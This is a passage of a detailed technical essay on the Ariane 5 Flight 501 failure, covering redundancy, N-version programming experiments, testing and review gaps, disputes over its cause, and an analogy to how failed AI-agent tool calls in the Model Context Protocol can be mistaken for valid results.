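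Another possibility was to keep using the last valid measurements, and ESA adopted a version of this for the next flight. De Dalmau and Gigou list a change that freezes the inertial unit's values at the last valid ones if its processor stops, alongside changes to exception handling so that it would not stop. Frozen values can cover a short gap, such as the time needed to switch to a working backup. Over a longer period, the planned attitude keeps changing during the climb while the reading stays fixed, so the flight program calculates a growing deviation and turns the nozzles further and further to correct it.

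ESA's plan also included a review of double failures, to see whether a mission could continue in a degraded mode when both items of a duplicated pair malfunctioned. One result was a longer period in which the countdown could stop automatically, up to 7 seconds after H0, if equipment failed during main engine ignition. This allows some double failures to be caught before liftoff. It would not have helped Flight 501, whose units worked correctly until half a minute after the boosters lit.

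Harris proposed that the flight computer should have ordered the launcher's destruction as soon as it lost both units. On this flight, that would have brought the explosion forward by only about two seconds. He worried more that a milder misreading might have turned the rocket gently towards a populated area, and he called it "blind luck" that the actual commands were violent enough to break it up. The town of Kourou is 15 kilometres from the launch pad. At its speed when the units failed, the launcher would have needed about 63 seconds to cover that distance, or somewhat less if it kept accelerating. Ground controllers could also destroy the launcher, and did send a command to do so, so a disaster in the town would have required them to miss or misjudge the deviation for most of a minute. Harris's scenario is therefore unlikely, but he is right that the violence of the correction depended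 on what flight values the diagnostic bits happened to represent.

Rejecting the diagnostic pattern would therefore have changed how the launcher was lost and perhaps delayed the loss by some seconds. Loer's graph is compatible with this because it explains the breakup at H0 + 39 seconds, which required the false nozzle commands. Without those commands, the launcher would have stayed on course a little longer but could not have reached its orbit.

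Le Lann nevertheless regarded mixing error messages with flight data as a fault that could cause a future failure. If the active unit had failed while the backup was healthy, its diagnostic pattern might still have reached the flight program before the switch to the backup was complete, and the nozzles would have responded to false attitude data until good data arrived.

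## Why the backup unit failed in the same way

When the active inertial unit failed, the flight computer could not switch to the backup, which had stopped about 0.05 seconds earlier.

The Inquiry Board also writes that the backup had stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. This is consistent with the 50-millisecond gap between the failures, because a new cycle could have begun in between. If it began 20 milliseconds after the backup stopped, for example, the active unit stopped 30 milliseconds into it. Le Lann puts the backup's failure "72 ms earlier", which confuses the length of the cycle with the interval between the failures.

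The Board does not explain why identical units stopped at slightly different times. Each unit had its own gyros and accelerometers, so their values of BH, the variable that overflowed, probably differed a little. If BH grew steadily over the 29 seconds from lift-off to the overflow, a difference of less than 0.2% would account for the 0.05-second gap.

The order of the failures hardly mattered. If the active unit had stopped first, the flight computer could have switched to the backup, but the backup would have run for only 50 more milliseconds. As a hot standby, it was already running the same program on the same flight, so it hit the same overflow. A backup that was switched off would have avoided the overflow, but it could not have aligned itself in flight.

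### Random and systematic faults

A random hardware fault, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out memory chip, develops in one device. An identical device next to it may last years longer, so a duplicate gives good protection against such faults.

A systematic fault is an error in the design or specification, so every copy has it from the start and fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Software faults are systematic because programs do not wear out. Hardware designs can contain systematic faults too. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

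The rule that shut down two healthy units reflected what the Board calls a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the development of Ariane 5. Developers assumed software was correct until shown to be at fault, so they treated an exception as a sign of broken hardware.

The Board preferred to assume the opposite, that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct. It recommended that the programme reconsider which components it classed as critical, taking into account software failures, particularly single points of failure. The two inertial units ran the same program, so an error in it could stop both, even though neither unit would appear as a single point of failure on a diagram of the equipment.

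### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each unit has a probability p of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that both units fail is p². For p = 0.001, that is one flight in a million.

Now suppose that a fraction b of each unit's failures comes from causes that stop both units together. The remaining failures are independent. The probability of losing both units is then approximately:

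P(both fail) ≈ b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

| Shared fraction b | Shared part | Independent part | Both units fail | Roughly one flight in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.00010081 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

If one failure in ten has a shared cause, losing both units is about a hundred times as likely as the independent calculation predicts. If all failures have a shared cause, the second unit adds no protection. Even if only one in a hundred does (b = 0.01), the probability of losing both is about 0.000011, eleven times the independent figure.

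A third identical unit would barely change these results. With b = 0.1, it would reduce the independent part from about 0.0000008 to less than 0.000000001, but the shared part would remain at 0.0001. Engineers can lower the shared part only by removing shared causes or making the units differ.

Nobody has published values of p and b for the Ariane units, and a fixed probability per flight does not describe the overflow very well. For this fault, b was 1, and p rose from practically 0 on Ariane 4's trajectories to practically 1 on Flight 501's.

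### Silent units, wrong values and voting

The Board described the redundancy on Ariane 5 as considerable, but Le Lann called it the weakest type imaginable, a single spare identical to the original. Besides the unwritten assumption that a failed unit would stop sending data, he identified a second one, that at most one unit would fail during a flight.

The number of units a system needs depends on how they fail. If units stop sending when they fail, f + 1 units are enough to survive f failures, because the receiver can use any unit that is still sending. Two units then cover one failure, as the Ariane designers intended.

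A failed unit that keeps sending wrong values is harder to handle because the receiver needs a majority vote. The working units must outnumber the faulty ones, so tolerating f failures requires a total of n > 2f units, or at least three for one failure and five for two. Le Lann argues that designers must plan for this case unless they have specified how a unit will fail. He also argues that they should derive f from the units' measured reliability and the length of the flight instead of assuming it is 1.

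But the rule limits only the number of faulty units, and a shared design fault can affect all of them. If Ariane 5 had carried three identical inertial units and a voting program, the voter would have rejected the first unit's diagnostic pattern when that unit overflowed, and kept the two matching measurements. When the second unit overflowed a few hundredths of a second later, only one good measurement would have been left. The two failed units had stopped on the same error, so their diagnostic patterns might have matched, and the voter would then have chosen the pattern over the measurement. The third unit would have stopped at about the same time anyway, as would the rest in a set of five or seven identical units.

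Le Lann accepts this. He writes that more units would not have saved Flight 501, though he still counts the lack of a third unit as a fault that could cause a later loss. He argues that identical copies are acceptable only if engineers have proved that the design contains no fault that could stop them all, and that otherwise the copies must differ. He prefers proof, but a proof about BH would have needed the trajectory data missing from the unit's specification.

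### Programs written separately

In software, design diversity means using several separately designed programs to do the same job. The idea goes back at least to 1975, when the computer scientist Brian Randell wrote that software needs "redundancy of design" rather than simple copies (recounted in De Florio, 2016, *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*). *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (De Florio, 2016) lists the lack of such diversity among the faults of the Ariane scheme.

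The best-known form is N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority result. Each program will contain mistakes, but the designers hope the mistakes will differ, so that the majority result is still correct when one program is wrong.

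By 1986, engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing. In the Swedish railways' control system around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Two programs are enough in these cases because, when they disagree, the aircraft can still land safely using backup procedures and a train can wait. A launcher half a minute into its flight cannot stop and wait, so it needs a correct attitude value, not just a warning that one of two values is wrong.

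### The Knight and Leveson experiment

If separately written programs fail independently, a system of three can be far more reliable than any one alone. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote their own version of the same program in Pascal. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each version, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

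Knight and Leveson next ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times. Each run produced 241 values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. The programs rarely failed, with an average failure rate of about 0.0007. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

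Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so the test was whether this happened too often. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the programs' individual failure rates, independence gives:

- P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇), the probability that no program fails on a given input
- P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, found by adding up the 27 ways this can happen
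- 1 − P₀ − P₁, the probability that two or more fail

Multiplying the last probability by one million gives an expected count of about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual count was 1,255, about ten times as many and roughly 100 standard deviations above the expected value, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

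About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some programmers, for instance, checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that 180 degrees means a straight line just as zero does. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. The shared faults found in the early analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same errors.

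Voting still removed about 94% of the failures. The later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three with typical failure rates would have failed at a rate of about 3p², or 0.0000015, where p is the failure rate of a single program. The real groups failed more than 20 times as often as that.

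### How far the result extends

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence. One of those experiments used a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms in detail, which in their view left the programmers little room to write different programs.

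The objection about students is reasonable, though the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also produced several faults that others shared. The claim about method is weaker. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA later had 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The team's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, says that hardware failures from physical wear are independent, but that design faults in software are not necessarily so.

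Experiments of this size cannot settle the matter for the most demanding uses. American aviation rules are commonly taken to allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, and a million tests without a shared failure would provide little evidence about a rate that low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to do so.

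AI systems have since made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average before voting would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that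 independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model.

A second inertial program would have helped Ariane 5 only if its programmers had handled BH differently. They might have protected the conversion or stored the number in a larger format, and one unit would then have kept running. But they would have worked from the same specification, which included the alignment after lift-off and the shutdown rule but left out the trajectory data. The specification was part of the problem on Ariane 5, unlike in the 1986 experiment, where Knight and Leveson had corrected theirs beforehand and did not blame it for any of the shared faults. The partners who agreed to leave BH unprotected could also have made the same decision for both programs.

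## Why tests and reviews missed the fault, and how the cause is disputed

The overflow happened on a normal flight with every part of the launcher working, and it would have happened again on any launch that followed the same trajectory. Engineers reproduced it on the ground after the loss. The programme had tested the flight control system at four levels, but nobody had made a similar run before the launch.

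### Four levels of testing

The Inquiry Board lists the levels in order:

1. Equipment qualification, which tests each device separately.
2. Software qualification, which covers the flight computer's software.
3. Stage integration.
4. System validation tests.

Each level of testing was supposed to check what the previous one could not, so that together they would cover every subsystem and the whole system. The second level did not include the inertial unit's software, which therefore depended on the equipment tests.

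Those tests were rigorous about environmental conditions and exceeded the conditions engineers expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory.

No laboratory bench can reproduce a launcher's large accelerations in all three directions, so a complete unit can be tested under real flight conditions only in flight. Engineers can approximate those conditions on the ground by turning the unit on a turntable and feeding in artificial accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure if the supplier had run it or the programme had required it before accepting the unit.

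The supplier did not test the unit against the Ariane 5 trajectory, mainly because the unit's specification did not include that trajectory and so did not require the test. The specification also omitted the operating limits that resulted from how the supplier had built the unit. If it had stated the largest value of BH that the software could handle, someone who knew the trajectory could have checked whether the flight would exceed it. The Board wanted to make declaring such limits mandatory for every mission-critical device.

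### The 1992 decision

Tests at the Functional Simulation Facility, at the main contractor's site, were a second opportunity to find the fault. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the flight computer's nozzle commands changed the simulated launcher's motion and that motion determined the next measurements. They simulated the planned trajectory, trajectories disturbed by the atmosphere or by variations in the launcher, and equipment failures followed by recovery.

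Much of the equipment in these simulations was real, but software models replaced the two inertial units. Real units were used only in some open-loop tests, where the flight computer's commands did not affect the next measurements. The Board understood these tests to be checks of the electrical connections and basic communication over the databus.

The original plan had been different. Engineers had considered two ways to include the real units:

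- **Method A** puts the unit on a table that turns about three axes, so that its gyros sense real rotation, and replaces only the accelerometer signals with simulated ones. It is accurate but expensive.
- **Method B** replaces both the gyro and the accelerometer signals with simulated ones, fed in through a test connector. It is cheaper, but its accuracy depends on the simulation.

Either method would have run the unit's complete software. The project chose method B, then reversed the decision in 1992 and left the real units out. It gave four reasons, which relate to the overflow as follows.

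| Reason given | Bearing on the overflow |
|---|---|
| The units should count as fully qualified at equipment level | Equipment qualification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory |
| The test electronics could not produce signals as precise as the navigation software needed | Fairly inaccurate signals would still have caused the overflow |
| Engineers can simulate failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment | A model reproduces only the failures that its authors include |
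| The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the electronics and could reduce precision further | BH took about 29 seconds to reach its limit, so a few milliseconds hardly mattered |

By a rough calculation, the test needed little precision, because the unit would still have failed if the test signals had made BH a quarter too small. If BH had kept growing steadily for the 10 seconds of alignment that remained after the overflow, it would have reached about 135% of the limit.

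The Board accepted the four arguments as technically valid. But a system test should also show whether the whole system works for its particular purpose, and the Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that the unit had been validated because it was qualified on its own or had flown on Ariane 4. The Board would have accepted a less accurate simulation that included the real equipment, since engineers could demonstrate the guidance system's precision by analysis and computer simulation.

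The first of the four reasons was the weakest. The system tests left out the real units because the equipment tests had supposedly covered them, but the equipment tests had left out the trajectory. The Board accepts simulators in place of real equipment only if testers first check carefully that earlier tests covered the equipment completely, and that check would have revealed that the trajectory was missing.

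The other three reasons concern the unit's hardware and its connection to the simulation. They do not explain why engineers ran the unit's software by itself on an ordinary computer only after the loss.

The Board writes that including the units in the system simulations "could" have revealed the failure. In *LONG DRAFT*, the first version of his critique of Jézéquel and Meyer, Garlington (1997) gives two reasons to be more confident that it would have. First, the fault occurred on the normal flight profile without any earlier malfunction, so testers would very likely have run that case. Second, the result was a complete shutdown, which they could hardly have missed.

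### What a model of the unit could not reveal

The models did not simulate the inertial unit in detail, so the overflow could not occur in them. They also made it harder to discover that the flight computer would read a failure report as flight data. If a model sends a valid angle in every cycle, the flight program never receives a failure report, so it passes the test whether or not it can recognise one.

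Simulating equipment failures does not necessarily solve this problem. The Board does not describe how the models represented a failed inertial unit. If a simulated unit simply stopped sending data, the test would show that the flight computer could switch to the backup in that case, but the real unit put a diagnostic pattern on the databus. If the people who write the model and those who write the flight program share a wrong idea of how a unit fails, the test will confirm that idea.

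*Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker, 2018) proposes that the software of an autonomous system should cope with any data it may receive from the physical components, including data from a component that is breaking down. This design principle would require a broader test.

Testing every possible message is rarely practical. A 16-bit word has 65,536 patterns, which a computer can try quickly, but four such words have about 18 billion billion combinations. It is easier to make a real unit fail on the bench, record what it sends and feed the recording to the flight program. The Ariane 5 programme already had real units connected to the flight computer in its open-loop tests, so it probably could have done this without the full simulation. Such a test would have exposed the misreading, but it would have exposed the overflow only if the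 unit had also received data from an Ariane 5 trajectory.

### What the reviews missed

The Board considered reviews even more important than tests for preventing failures. All the major partners and some outside experts took part in them and dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures. The Board acknowledged that an error like this one is hard to find. It still called the review process a contributory factor, because the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the inertial unit's software, had not realised that the tests could not expose those limits, and had not foreseen the possible effects of running the alignment function in flight.

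Four of the Board's recommendations address these gaps directly:

- **R2** asks for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, realistic input data and complete closed-loop tests. Complete simulations must take place before any mission.
- **R5** asks for a review of all flight software, including software embedded in equipment. Reviewers should identify every unstated assumption about the values that equipment supplies, and check it against the restrictions on that equipment's use.
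- **R10** asks for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.
- **R12** asks engineers to give the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code, and to keep the two consistent.

R10 requires the least work of the four and addresses the problem closest to its origin. If the specification had included the trajectory, the supplier would have had to test the unit against it, and reviewers would have had the figures they needed to judge BH. R2 provides a second chance to catch the problem if someone leaves out a requirement again.

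R5 and R12 depend more on the people who carry them out. The partners had discussed BH and agreed to leave it unprotected, so a reviewer who only confirmed that an analysis existed would have found one. The Board seems to have recognised this, since in R9 it asks reviewers to consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that verifications were done.

Le Lann doubts that better testing can give enough assurance. He argues that it would take dozens of years to test a complex system thoroughly enough for the reliability that a customer such as ESA demands, so projects cut testing to fit their budgets and schedules. He calls Flight 501 a "rather costly" continuation of an incomplete testing procedure. His general point is sound, but this fault would have appeared in a single test run of the planned flight.

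### Code analysis after the loss

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One form, abstract interpretation, can calculate a range for each variable that is certain to include every value the variable can take. Suppose a program multiplies a number between 0 and 100 by 400 and stores the result as a 16-bit signed integer. The result can be as high as 40,000, but the integer can hold at most 32,767, so the analyser reports a possible overflow even if no test has produced one.

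Cousot and Cousot (2001) write in *Verification of Embedded Software* that an analysis of this kind found the origin of the Ariane error after the loss. They cite a May 1998 paper by Lacan and colleagues, published about seven months after the second Ariane 5 flight, but do not say whether the analysis took place before that flight. The method has since become practical for large programs. In *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues report using it to verify automatically that large embedded aerospace programs contain no run-time errors, a class that includes the overflow.

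Cousot and Cousot explain that the method relies on approximation, so it cannot catch every kind of software error. The calculated range may also be wider than the real one, which produces false alarms. In the example above, if the input never exceeded 80 in practice, the result would always fit.

An automatic warning would also have been unlikely to save Flight 501. The engineers had already listed BH as a variable at risk and decided that its margin of safety was large. An analyser would have repeated the warning, and without the Ariane 5 trajectory they could have dismissed it for the same reason. A project rule requiring evidence for every dismissed warning would have helped more.

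### The Board's account and Le Lann's objection

The Board attributes the loss of guidance and attitude information to specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software. The best argument for this view is that each step of the failure inside the unit followed from a decision about its software. The alignment function ran when it was not needed, the conversion of BH was unprotected, and the specification required any exception to stop the processor. Changing any one of these decisions would have kept the units running.

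Le Lann accepts the sequence of events but objects to calling the accident a software failure. In his view, the faults were in system engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into a complete specification for each part before anyone builds it. That work includes dimensioning, his term for choosing sizes such as the number of bits for a variable. The right size for BH depended on the launcher's speed, which a programmer cannot work out from the code.

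Le Lann supports this with a thought experiment. If the supplier had built the conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have blamed a hardware design error. He concludes that neither label identifies the real problem, which was that the result did not fit in the space provided for it. He adds that the flight would still have failed even if engineers had proved every part correct against its specification.

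This is a strong argument against blaming the programmers alone. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not suit the rocket. If the proof had assumed, as the designers did, that BH would stay within 16 bits, it would have been valid but would not have prevented the failure on Ariane 5.

But Le Lann's argument proves less than he claims. Under the same specification, the programmers protected four of the seven variables at risk, and nothing in the Board's report suggests that the specification prevented them from protecting BH as well. A program that also protected BH would have met the specification and survived the flight. As far as the public evidence shows, the specification allowed the failure but did not make it unavoidable.

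Le Lann also writes that the Board's recommendations focus almost exclusively on software engineering, but several concern the whole system, including R2 on complete system tests, R10 on trajectory data and R14 on clearer cooperation between the partners. His criticism fits the Board's one-sentence statement of the cause better than it fits the rest of the report.

### Reuse without a contract

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, attribute the fault to how the project reused the Ariane 4 software. Their method gives each program module a contract stating what must be true before the module runs, what it guarantees afterwards and what must remain true throughout. The first part, the precondition, matters most here, and it requires that BH not exceed the stated maximum.

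They argue that the designers' analysis was correct for Ariane 4 and that engineers may omit a check if they have proved that the condition cannot occur. The unacceptable step was to reuse the module on another launcher when its code did not state the limit on which that analysis depended. They think a contract would "probably" have prevented the crash, and they describe three ways it could have helped:

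- Reviewers could have checked that every use of the module met its precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer consider this the most important benefit.
- During testing, the program could have checked the precondition automatically.
- The same check could have run in flight, though they concede that the limit on processor load would probably have ruled this out.

Garlington disputes all three. He says a review could succeed only if five things happened: someone wrote the precondition correctly, and the reviewers had the right expertise, read the code and not just other documents, picked out this precondition from many others, and had the Ariane 5 data. If the five steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of at least 87% for the review to have an even chance of success (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). They are not independent, since a reviewer from the main contractor might have had both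 the expertise and the data. But the main contractor had also taken part in the decision to leave the trajectory out.

Scaling complicates the first step. The lecture slides *Introduction* (Miné, 2012) reproduce the failing line of Ada, which multiplies a value by a scale factor before converting it to an integer. With an invented scale of 0.01 units of BH per integer unit, the largest acceptable BH would be 327.67, not 32,767. If a programmer set the maximum at 32,767, a BH of 400 would pass the check and then overflow, because it becomes 40,000 after scaling.

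Garlington objects that the proposed contract takes an integer as its input. This is true of the web version he reviewed, but Jézéquel and Meyer's printed version takes a floating-point number. His objection that the contract has no lower limit applies to both versions.

Garlington's argument about testing is stronger. The supplier had no Ariane 5 trajectory data, and Ariane 4 data would not have violated the precondition. The full-flight simulations did not include the unit's software, so they would never have run the check. Testing with such checks on and then flying with them off is also risky, because turning them off changes the program's timing and machine code. Garlington had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with the checks on and faulty code with them off.

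Checking the contract in flight would not have been enough either, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception. The unit would also have needed a different response, such as ignoring the alignment result and continuing to send attitude data.

Jézéquel and Meyer's strongest point still holds despite these objections. The source code stated no limit on BH. A visible limit would have given every later reader a reason to ask how large BH could become on Ariane 5, even if the reader didn't know the answer. A contract would therefore plausibly have improved the chances of finding the fault, but this doesn't show that it would probably have prevented the crash.

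Meyer later went further and called Design by Contract a "necessary condition" for avoiding similar failures. In an online discussion in August 1997, Robert Dewar, a developer of Ada compilers, replied that Meyer's argument showed at best that the method might have been sufficient. Dewar was right, since a realistic test of the unchanged software would have revealed the fault without any contract.

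Le Lann and Meyer each argued that the disaster called for the method they were already promoting. Le Lann's research group had developed a method of proof-based system engineering like the one he recommends, and Meyer's company sold tools for Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts. Garlington had worked on flight control software in Ada. These professional interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong.

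### Facts and the word "cause"

All four accounts agree that BH exceeded a limit suited to Ariane 4 and that nobody had checked that limit against the Ariane 5 trajectory. Their factual disagreements are smaller. For example, Jézéquel and Meyer write that no handler caught the exception, so it crashed the software, while the Board found that the software detected the exception and responded as specified. The Board's account is more reliable because the Board had examined the code.

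Other factual questions are about what would have happened if the project had done something differently, such as whether reviewers would have noticed a contract. That depends on how they worked, and no public record settles it. Experiments could at least measure how often reviewers find such a fault with and without contracts, but Garlington points out that Jézéquel and Meyer offered no such data.

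The disagreement over whether to call the failure a "software design error", a "system engineering fault" or a "reuse error" is mostly about what "cause" means. If a cause is anything without which the loss would not have happened, the unprotected conversion, the needless alignment, the shutdown rule and the missing trajectory test were all causes. Le Lann can call the 16-bit limit a dimensioning fault and the Board can call it a design error without disagreeing about what the software did.

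The label still affects who gets blamed and what the next project pays for. Le Lann wanted to clear the software engineers and have future projects prove the system design before anyone writes code. Jézéquel and Meyer wanted explicit contracts on reused modules. The Board made recommendations on code, specifications, tests, reviews and the organisation of the project. That was the safer choice for the next flight, since the same mistake had passed through all of them.

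## How a failed tool call comes to look like a result

On Flight 501, the active inertial unit sent a report of its failure where the flight computer expected a measurement. Something similar can happen when an AI agent's tool call fails. The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Flight 501 | AI agent | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit | Tool | Supplies data that the receiver cannot obtain itself |
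| Word on the databus | Tool result | Carries the data, or something else in its place |
| Flight computer | Model | Interprets what arrives and decides what to do |
| Nozzle command | The agent's next action, such as an answer or another tool call | Puts the decision into effect |

The analogy is limited because the two receivers process their input very differently. The flight program applied a fixed layout to the bits, so it could calculate an angle from almost any pattern. A language model reads text, so it can in principle recognise "Service under maintenance" as a notice rather than a temperature.

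The inertial unit put its diagnostic pattern directly on the databus, whereas a tool result usually passes through several programs written by different people before the model reads it. Any of these programs can lose the information that the call failed.

### The path of a failed call

Suppose a user asks an agent for the temperature in New York while the weather service's database is down for maintenance. The failure starts at the service and passes through a wrapper and the harness to the model.

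The service replies over HTTP, the protocol that web services use, and its reply includes a status code. Codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and those in the 500s a problem with the server. A service that is temporarily unavailable should send 503. If it instead sends 200, the code for success, with the sentence "Service under maintenance", the reply lacks an error code from the start. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* states that such replies are common and that agents often mistake them for correct answers, but it gives no figures for either claim.

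A service can also signal a failure with the wrong code. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial web services, found one that returned code 400 instead of the proper 429 when it received requests too quickly. An agent that received the 400 would look for a mistake in its request when it only needed to wait.

The wrapper is a small program that turns the model's tool call into a request to the service, and the service's reply into a tool result. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting language models to tools, defines a field named isError that marks a tool result as failed. When the service returns code 503, the wrapper's code will typically raise an exception. If the wrapper's programmer has written nothing to catch it, the protocol's toolkits for Python and TypeScript catch it and set isError to true.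 But if the programmer has written code that catches the exception and returns its message, the toolkit receives an ordinary piece of text and treats it as a success. For an uncaught exception, the TypeScript toolkit also copies the exception's message into the result, whereas the Python toolkit reports only that the tool failed. In TypeScript, an uncaught exception and a caught one can therefore give results that differ only in the flag:

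```json
{"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "503 Service Unavailable"}], "isError": true}
{"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "503 Service Unavailable"}], "isError": false}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide for Python programmers, says never to return an error message from a tool, because the message then looks like the answer. Programmers can easily make this mistake because catching an exception keeps the program running and returning the message seems helpful. On Flight 501, one conversion had no protective code, so an exception there stopped the unit. But in a wrapper built with these toolkits, leaving out protective code is safer than adding code that returns the error message as text.

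The harness then copies the tool result into the model's input. The result holds its text in the content field and its error flag in a separate field, isError. The Model Context Protocol's Kotlin reference describes the content field as what the model will see as the tool's output, but a harness that copies only this field drops the flag. A harness for a Claude model has to copy isError to the is_error field in Anthropic's format to keep it. If a model's input format has no such field, the harness has to say in the text that the call failed.

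When the model reads the result, the wording may be the only remaining sign that the call failed. "503 Service Unavailable" is still fairly clear. But a wrapper that looks for a temperature in a reply without one may drop the wording too and return only null, a value that programs use for "nothing here". Once one program has dropped the mark of failure, the next cannot restore it by copying accurately. It would have to work out from the content that something had gone wrong.

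### The error flag in the Model Context Protocol

The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 follows one from November 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). It separates two kinds of error:

- A protocol error concerns the request itself or the server. For example, the request may name a tool that does not exist. The server returns an error code and no tool result.
- A tool execution error occurs while the server is carrying out the call. For example, a web service may fail or a value may be out of range. The server returns a tool result with isError set to true and an explanation in the content.

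The specification's example of a tool execution error is a message that the departure date must be in the future, followed by the current date. A model that reads this can choose another date and try again, so applications should pass such errors on to the model. They may also pass on protocol errors, but recovery from those is less likely, according to the specification.

*Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted Model Context Protocol proposal, moved the boundary between the two kinds of error by reclassifying invalid inputs as tool execution errors. The change was meant to let the model read what was wrong with its input and correct it without human help.

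The error flag is optional, and a result without it counts as a success. *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for PHP programmers, gives the flag's default as false. If a tool's author never considered errors, anything the tool returns will therefore count as a success.

A failed call can also count as a success in JSON-RPC, the format the protocol uses for its messages, which has its own way of reporting errors. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript programmers, describes a tool error as a successful JSON-RPC result with isError set to true. The specification's example of a failed call gives the result type as "complete". Monitoring software that counted only JSON-RPC errors would record this call as successful.

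The flag's main limit is that it shows whether the tool ran correctly, not whether the content it returned is true. If the weather service sends its maintenance notice with code 200, the wrapper may process the reply without error and report success.

The protocol partly remedies this by allowing a tool to declare an output schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it returns and the type of value in each. The server must return results that match the schema, and the client, the program that calls the server, should check that they do. In the specification's weather example, the temperature must be a number, so the check would reject a maintenance notice in that field but accept the temperature of the wrong city.

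### Four misleading results

Suppose a user asks how many orders customer 1042 placed in September. The following results are invented examples, and each arrives with isError set to false.

| Case | Content of the result | What happened | Can a reader see the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error text | `Service under maintenance` | The service was unavailable | Yes |
| Placeholder | `{"order_count": "[REDACTED]"}` | The service withheld the number | Yes |
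| Empty result | `{"orders": []}` | The service did not recognise the customer number's format | No, because the customer may have placed no orders |
| Answer to a different question | `{"order_count": 318}` | The service ignored the month and counted every order since 2019 | No |

Error text is the closest match for Ariane's diagnostic pattern, since in both cases a component's report about its own failure takes the place of the data. A placeholder matches a little less well because it also takes the place of a value but need not describe a failure. Some placeholders are also ambiguous. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) report in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* that a database of metabolic models returned null as the organism for one model, although its website showed the organism elsewhere. A reader who saw only the null might conclude that nobody had recorded the organism.

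An empty result contains nothing that looks out of place, because an empty list is a valid value and often the correct one. *ALTK* includes "No results found" among its examples of replies that only seem correct, but the same message is correct when there are no results. An agent cannot distinguish these cases using the reply alone.

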